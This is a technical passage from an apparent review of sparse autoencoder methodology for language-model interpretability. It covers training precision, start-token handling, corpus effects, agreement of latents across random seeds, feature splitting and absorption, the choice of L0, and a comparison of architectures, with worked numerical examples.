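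Precision also matters more in training than in use. Lieberum and colleagues trained their Gemma dictionaries in 32-bit, then ran the dictionaries and the model in both 32-bit and bfloat16. They found a negligible difference in how well the dictionaries preserved the model's predictions. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, used bfloat16 for all activations and computations. It cites the Gemma result in support, but that result is little evidence about training. SAELens' developers report that dictionaries often train badly in bfloat16, for reasons they don't know, and advise users to compare quality after changing the format. TransformerLens' advice to skip weight processing at reduced precision applies to Mixtral and other models.

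### The start-of-text token and context length

Many models are trained with a special token at the start of a text. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for some models trained without it, because attention heads often attend to the first position when nothing else is relevant, and information about the token there is lost. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that activations at the first position also have disproportionately large norms.

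Including the start token makes a large difference in Gemma models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) examined activations in which a few values are far larger than the rest. On a short test sentence, Gemma 7B and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 produced these activations only when the start token was included. Gemma 3 also produced them without the token, but they were much smaller. Omitting the token also made every Gemma model worse at predicting text, so omitting it is hard to justify for these models.

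Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the token's own activation. *Llama Scope* puts the token in front of every document but excludes its activation from training. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the activations of start, end and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also exclude the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because the activations of these tokens also have much larger norms.

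A single token can dominate a dictionary's average error. Suppose the squared error is 100 on each of 127 ordinary tokens and 1,000,000 on the start token. The average is about 7,900 over all 128 tokens, but 100 if the start token is excluded. Researchers can defend including or excluding the start token as long as they state their choice, but the resulting averages are not comparable.

Running a dictionary on longer texts than it was trained on can cause errors. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and Bloom's dictionaries were trained on only the first 128 positions. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* examines the dictionary at the embeddings, where each activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. About 50 of its 24,576 latents track position, and each usually covers a range of positions. Beyond position 128, these latents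 fire in the wrong places, and the reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar magnitude. The paper also reports errors in other latents, such as one that should fire on arrows like "->" but also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in the text.

This caused a disagreement about the quality of Bloom's dictionaries. Another researcher replaced the activations at the input to block 1 with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured a prediction loss of 6.45. Bloom had reported 3.33, close to the original model's 3.3. The results agreed once both researchers used texts of at most 128 tokens. Anyone who applies the legal latent to long contracts should therefore cut them into short pieces first.

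The problem may be much smaller in newer models, which don't use learned vectors for absolute positions. Dictionaries for Pythia, which encodes position differently, don't seem to have it. But position still affects the scores. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error started close to zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens. In the residual stream it kept rising throughout the text, though more and more slowly. A dictionary will therefore tend to score better on short texts than on long ones.

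### The training corpus

The choice of training text can determine which features a dictionary represents well, and developers can defend many choices. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large general corpus, and the other on a million chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. Each explained about 81% of the variance in activations from its own corpus but only 74–75% in those from the other corpus, where it also used more latents per token.

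The gap was much larger for one direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. This is probably because harmful requests are rare in the Pile, and a dictionary of limited width gains little from using a latent for something rare. The corpus mattered more than the model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The experiment used one training run per corpus, so part of the gap could come from the random seed.

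Results for Gemma point the same way. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base model preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. When they compared types of text, the dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect that this is because the training text was mostly English. (The text on which a researcher later scores a dictionary is a separate choice.)

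*FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training dictionaries on text that the model generates itself, so researchers don't have to choose an outside corpus. They still have to decide how to generate the text, and rare subjects may remain rare in it.

In the legal example, a failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. If a dictionary trained on web pages has no latent for, say, maritime law, the model may still represent maritime law, and a dictionary trained on court decisions might find it.

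## Do two training runs find the same features?

A search for a maritime-law latent can also fail because of the random seed, which determines the weights a dictionary starts training from. If a language model had one fixed set of features and training always found it, two seeds would give the same latents in a different order. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training dictionaries that differ only in the seed. Between 3% and 81% of the latents reappeared in other runs, depending on the type of dictionary and the measure.

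### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers pair them by comparing their directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
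| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The simplest method matches each latent in the first dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the second. This matches both a₁ and a₂ to b₁, and the average cosine is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40)/3 = 0.75. One-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. If b₁ is matched to a₁, the highest possible total is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. If b₁ is matched to a₂, the total is 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.10, so this pairing is better, with an average of 0.70. Even with 20 latents in each dictionary, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

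Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this average as their measure of agreement, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_π Σ_i |cos(a_i, b_π(i))|

Here n is the number of latents and π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions also count as a match.

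Other studies count the latents whose partner is close enough, usually with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the example, two of the three pairs pass, which gives 67%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the share above 0.7 and a stricter share. Reporting all three is sensible because they can differ a good deal.

All these measures need a baseline, since even unrelated dictionaries produce some fairly good matches. Two random directions in d dimensions usually have a cosine close to zero, but the best of n random candidates reaches roughly √(2 ln n / d). This is about 0.16 for 16,384 latents and 768-dimensional activations, and about 0.33 for 1,024 latents and 128-dimensional activations. A best-match cosine of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for the larger dictionary but no better than chance for the smaller one.

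However, real latents tend to crowd together in places rather than spread out randomly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) therefore rotated one whole dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

### Why one study reports 30% and another 0.80

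Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but started from different weights.

Paulo and Belrose use a strict definition of a shared latent. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the dictionaries once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosines were at least 0.7. 42% of the latents were shared. In a larger dictionary, with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

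Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had sensible labels, and several of the published examples involve legal language. One latent fired on definite articles and other words common in "formal and legal language", and its label predicted its firing with 91% accuracy. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked examples with a good label in one dictionary and a poor one in the other, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. But a researcher with only the second dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no such feature.

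These results were surprising. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite it among earlier studies in which GPT-2 dictionaries shared over 90% of their latents. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and got a PW-MCC of about 0.80, compared with roughly 0.16 for the random baseline.

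The two results conflict less than they seem, because 30% is a share of latents and 0.80 is an average cosine. Suppose 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the other 40% have 0.55. The PW-MCC is then 0.80, but only 60% of the latents pass the 0.7 cut-off, and the strict definition would probably exclude some of those. Paulo and Belrose tried both one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching and found that this choice matters much less.

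The dictionaries also differed. The Llama dictionary had eight times as many latents as Song and colleagues' dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider. They also studied MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so their figure is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. The amount of training doesn't help explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia dictionaries on 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases overlap.

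Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and Lim and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on small models, and they defined agreement in yet other ways:

| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
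| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed across runs. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the latents easier to match, so runs that also shuffle the data may agree less. Sharing a seed can have a similar effect. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may have inflated the results of a study that matched its latents across layers.

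Studies disagree about whether TopK or ReLU dictionaries are more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries agree more, even at the same sparsity. In the conference version of their work, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that the training loss has many local optima, so different starting points can lead to different solutions, and that the jumps in TopK may make this worse. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable on GPT-2. With a little over 60 latents firing per token, 81% of ReLU latents recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. But Song and colleagues got their highest consistency scores from TopK and BatchTopK.

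The dispute seems to be mainly about ReLU. On the model that Song and colleagues used, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average matched cosine of 0.78 for TopK, close to their 0.80, but 0.82 for ReLU. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered the average. The ReLU dictionaries in *Beyond SAEs* had only about one dead latent each, so the ranking may depend on how well a training recipe keeps latents active. But ReLU reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK, both in *Beyond SAEs* and in tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, whose ReLU dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK.

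### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

A developer who watches only the reconstruction loss may stop training long before the latents settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but by then dictionaries from different seeds matched no better than random ones. Their average nearest-neighbour cosine then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30.

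Liu found the same pattern in Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter version, dictionaries of several widths reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline with enough training. The baseline is lower when activations have 1,024 numbers instead of 128, so these higher ratios don't necessarily mean closer matches.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high when the training recipe restarts latents that have stopped firing. In Liu's experiment, restarts raised the average cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level without restarts. Measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would have made the dictionaries look nearly identical. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that when longer training aligns the directions, agreement in when latents fire and what they do lags behind.

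To test the effect of training data in larger models, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from 2% to 17% to 29% as the data increased. For ReLU dictionaries, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million tokens, and several benchmark scores didn't consistently improve with more data.

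In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this is extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different seeds could overlap even less.

The encoder and decoder matchings agreed much earlier than the directions did. At 5 million tokens, both matchings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but only 2% passed the strict test. Getting the same partner from both matchings is weak evidence of a shared feature. In one ReLU example with cosines of around 0.5, the small-data latent fired on medical words, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

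More data doesn't guarantee full agreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if several conditions hold. One is that the training objective has a single best set of latents, and more data can't make that true. Another is that training gets closer to the best solution as data grows, which isn't guaranteed. In line with this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of latents that almost never recurred fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

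### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. They call a latent stable if it has a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

The reconstruction depended mostly on the stable latents. The researchers removed sets of latents from it, taking four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the explained variance and made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both far more.

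The explanations for unstable latents also used the word "substring" more often than those for stable latents (39% against 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% against 32%). Unstable latents thus tend to respond to spelling, capitals or punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and groups of related words.

Measuring stability can also reveal problems that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but the labels could still score highly. Heap and colleagues had already found high label scores for Pythia models with random weights.

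An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another contains ⅓(2, 2, 1), ⅓(−2, 1, 2) and ⅓(1, −2, 2). Each set is a basis of the same three-dimensional space. But no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so with a cut-off of 0.7, none of the directions in one dictionary would match any in the other.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs, so the runs seem to share a subspace even where their individual latents differ. They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter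 of the runs.

The evidence is less clear in GPT-2 than in the artificial example. GPT-2's unstable latents have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the full 768. Even a random direction would lie largely within a subspace of that size, so chance alone would produce some of the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

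A researcher with only one dictionary can't count how often its latents recur in other runs, but she may be able to predict it. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, such as how often a latent fires. Given a random stable latent and a random unstable one, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On GPT-2 small, the classifier did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for the new model, after which it ranked the pairs correctly 77% of the time.

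The evidence on whether Bloom's legal latent would reappear in another training run is mixed but fairly encouraging. His dictionary is of the ReLU type that was stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, but it reads an earlier layer, and they found earlier layers less stable. Latent 1414 fires on about 210 tokens per million. Song and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.84 for TopK latents in that frequency range, compared with 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. Only retraining the dictionary would show whether this latent reappears.

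### Does a matched latent have the same effect?

Two latents can have the same direction but fire on different tokens, in which case removing one would change the model differently from removing the other. Lim and colleagues found that matched pairs of their stable latents mostly fire together, with a median correlation of 0.90. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

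Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly tested whether matched latents have similar effects, using vision encoders (networks that turn images into activations) rather than language models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

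Each of the three settings had five dictionaries and 2,560 matched pairs. The share of pairs that passed was 12% in the middle of an encoder called DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of another encoder, SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as wide. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions. The two encoders' activations vary more in some directions than in others, which could make any two dictionaries look alike. To check for this in two of the settings, Li trained dictionaries on random data with the same pattern of variation, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed.

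Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed. In the middle of DINOv2, 208 out of 512 did. The reason becomes clear from the error that Li computes at the layer where the latents are removed:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths across all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The limit for passing corresponds to an error of 0.25. If two latents fire identically (ρ = r = 1) but c is only 0.7, the error is 0.6. If the directions almost coincide (c = 0.97) and r is still 1, the error is 1.03 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.16 when ρ is 0.95. By this standard, the usual cut-off of 0.7 for c is too low to support a claim about effects.

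This error predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it can be computed without running the later layers. The pass rates would change with a different limit. They might also differ in language models, or with dictionaries trained on more than the 4,000 images Li used.

### Does seed dependence show that the features aren't real?

A latent that appears in only one training run can still reflect a real feature of the model, because a dictionary may lack room for every feature or have several good ways to represent the same one. Song and colleagues tested the second case on artificial data with 80 known features, giving each dictionary 160 latents. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. With latents to spare, each run could represent the same feature in several good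 ways, and different runs settled on different ones.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature is real either. Two runs share their training data and architecture, so they can also share errors, as the brain-imaging packages did. Song and colleagues warn that a very consistent dictionary may still misrepresent the model.

Seed dependence refutes the claim that one dictionary lists all of a model's features. Some researchers had hoped for such a list because it might let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. But if a third of one dictionary's latents are missing from eight others, those eight can't all be complete. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as the universal list of features the model uses.

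Song and colleagues reply that high agreement is achievable. They cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scaling, if both reconstruct suitable data exactly with k latents at a time and meet some further conditions. Real dictionaries leave part of the variance unexplained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in practice.

Because unstable latents share a subspace, claims about groups of latents can still hold across runs. A researcher could still say that a certain subspace carries information about spelling, even if each run divides it into different latents. Claims about a single latent may not carry over. In the three-dimensional example, the activation (2, 2, 1) makes all three latents of the first dictionary fire, with strengths 2, 2 and 1, but only one latent of the second dictionary, with strength 3. Removing the first dictionary's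 first latent leaves (0, 2, 1), while removing the second dictionary's only active latent leaves (0, 0, 0).

Li's results give little support to another reply, that latents with different directions may still have the same effect because later layers might ignore the difference. If so, a claim such as "removing the legal feature lowers the probability of legal words" would still hold after a change of seed. But no pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less passed the test. Li also tried to imitate each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 matched pairs had either cosine at 0.7 or less, and this worked for at most 11 of them. The effect of removing latent 1414 from Bloom's dictionary is still a fact about that latent, whatever other seeds produce, but it is doubtful whether the latent should be called the model's legal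 feature.

A dictionary may be useful without being unique. If a latent detects legal text accurately, a legal search tool can use it even if no other training run would find it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that single runs are valuable for exploration but want stability to be measured when results are used for scientific claims or safety checks.

Good scores on tests of a dictionary's usefulness also don't show that training discovered features of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries with versions whose directions or firing patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

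## Do sparsity and dictionary size change which features appear?

Even with a fixed seed, a developer must choose a dictionary's width, sparsity and architecture. These settings affect how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, whether a concept gets one latent, several or none, and whether a latent that seems to represent a concept fires on every instance of it.

### Wider dictionaries split latents and add new ones

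When a dictionary gets wider, one latent often becomes several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider dictionary it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L", and anyone interested in the letter can use both.

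A wider dictionary might contain new features or only finer divisions of the old ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) tested this on eight GPT-2 small dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information the narrower dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the narrower dictionary was now representing the same thing twice. The result mostly depended on whether the latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the narrower dictionary.

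In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider dictionary's latents fell below this cut-off. One of them fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary. Adding all such latents reduced the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10%. Between dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart, so differences between training runs probably explain few of the 657. (The cut-off is itself an analysis choice, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma.)

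Some of the other latents are combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them to represent a blue square, while one with nine can have a single latent for each combination. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, even if the model has no separate feature for blue squares. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and a few others. The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so they may not fully capture many of the latents. Still, wider dictionaries clearly add features that narrower ones miss, and also divide or combine features that narrower ones already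 had.

### Absorption leaves holes in general latents

Feature absorption is a bigger problem than feature splitting. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent represents the general feature there instead.

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 on the token "short". If each direction has its own latent, both latents fire, with a total strength of 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can fire alone with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, but fewer latents fire and their total strength is lower, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "starts with S" latent must then not fire on "short", while still firing on other words that start with S.

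In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S but doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component. Removing latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

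Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found the same effect of width in most architectures, although the wider dictionaries had better label scores and reconstructions. Narrowing the dictionary reduces absorption but increases a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

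Some of what looks like absorption may be a mismatch between the researcher's categories and the dictionary's. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 Gemma dictionaries. In one, the best latent for the letter S represented something like "s near the start". It missed 682 tokens that start with S, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of these. That latent also fires on tokens that start with other letters, such as "estanding", so it isn't a special case of "starts with S".

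### Too low an L0 mixes features

If too few latents are allowed to fire at once, training can favor latents that mix features that tend to occur together. Suppose a layer represents legal language as (1, 0) and formal tone as (0, 1). Of 100 tokens, 10 are only legal, 10 are only formal, 20 are both and 60 are neither. The dictionary has two latents, but only one can fire on each token.

With the correct directions, the dictionary makes no error on tokens that have one feature or none. On the 20 tokens with both, the activation is (1, 1) and a single latent can reconstruct only one of the two numbers. The squared error is 1 for each of these tokens, or 20 in total. Now suppose the legal latent's direction turns to (0.8, 0.6):

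- On the 20 tokens with both features, it fires with strength 1.4 and gives (1.12, 0.84). The error is 0.04 each, or 0.8 in total.
- On the 10 tokens that are only legal, it fires with strength 0.8 and gives (0.64, 0.48). The error is 0.36 each, or 3.6 in total.
- On the 10 tokens that are only formal, the other latent still fires and makes no error.

The total error falls from 20 to 4.4, so training pushes the "legal" latent toward partly representing formal tone. If two latents could fire on each token, the correct dictionary would have no error, so mixing the two features would not reduce it.

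Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that when L0 is below the true number of active features, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They demonstrate this using five synthetic features, an average of two of which were active at a time. With an L0 of 2, the dictionary recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, four of the latents picked up a component of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

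In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the dictionary trained at the correct L0 again recovered every feature. The one trained at 18 still had many correct latents, but every latent in the one trained at 5 was wrong. The dictionary trained at 5 nevertheless had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 (4.88). Researchers often compare dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, which here would favour the dictionary trained at 5.

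Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They measured the average cosine similarity between a dictionary's latents, because latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at around 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. The two measures agree, which is good evidence that a very low L0 does damage, but weaker evidence for 200 in particular, because one of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range.

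### What each architecture favours

Architectures limit firing in different ways, and this affects which errors a dictionary tends to make.

| Architecture | How it limits firing | What it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (ReLU) | Penalises the sum of firing strengths | Few and weak firings | Understates strengths |
| TopK | Allows k latents per token | Equal detail on every token | Ignores that some tokens have more features than others |
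| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | A separate cut-off for each latent | Hard to reach a chosen L0 |
| Matryoshka | Usually as BatchTopK, but with nested dictionaries | General features in the first latents | Worse reconstruction, more merging of correlated features |

The drawback of L1 follows from the training objective. If a single feature has strength a, the dictionary's estimate z is the value that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is a − λ/2. Every strength is therefore too low by λ/2, and features weaker than λ/2 disappear.

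A Matryoshka dictionary contains smaller nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. For example, the smallest might use the first 4,096 latents, the next the first 8,192, and the largest all 16,384. This discourages absorption. If the first 4,096 latents include "starts with S" but not "short", the smallest dictionary would lose information whenever "starts with S" didn't activate on "short". But the smallest dictionary is also narrow, and narrow dictionaries merge correlated features, as SAELens' training guide warns.

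The recommended architecture has changed quickly. Bricken and colleagues used L1 in 2023, and TopK and JumpReLU versions for language models followed in 2024. By April 2026, SAELens' guide labelled both L1 and TopK "legacy" and described BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka as state of the art. Bloom's legal latent therefore comes from a legacy architecture, and much of the evidence on random seeds comes from a different one, TopK.

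The newer designs do better on only some measures, and the ranking of architectures can also depend on L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 dictionaries and found that Matryoshka did best on five of eight measures for Gemma 2 2B at the usual L0 values, though Chanin later judged two of those five too unreliable to use. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead, and wide L1 dictionaries were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

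### Which settings recover known features?

Synthetic data allow a direct test because the researcher knows every feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features were correlated, and many could occur only with a more general one. They trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents, using five architectures and L0 values from 15 to 45. They treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computed an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

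Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision for all the architectures. The ranking stayed mostly the same when the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy changed, but L1 dictionaries had the most accurate directions when a feature's strength varied a lot between activations.

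Results were much worse on other synthetic data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested which settings lead L1 dictionaries to recover 256 features in 64 dimensions and which lead them to merge features that occur together. None of the 200 main runs recovered all the features or merged a pair by the study's definition. They ended in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase, with nearly perfect reconstruction but few latents close to a true feature. Training for twice as long didn't help in the setting Plascencia tested. None of another 3,300 runs with a more common training method recovered all the features either.

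Width and sparsity still affected how closely latents matched features. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a closely matching latent (a cosine of at least 0.95) from 0.1% to 3.6%. As the sparsity penalty increased from 0.0001 to 0.003, the typical best cosine rose from 0.47 to 0.73, but at 0.01 it fell to 0.58.

None of the main runs came close to the correct L0, so these results don't refute the claim that the correct L0 recovers the features. In the 256-latent dictionaries, at least 12 times as many latents fired as there were active features. The features were also more crowded than in *SynthSAEBench*, with up to eight active in 64 dimensions compared with 34 in 768. The results do show that adjusting an L1 penalty may never produce the correct L0, and that reconstruction can be good even when L0 is wrong.

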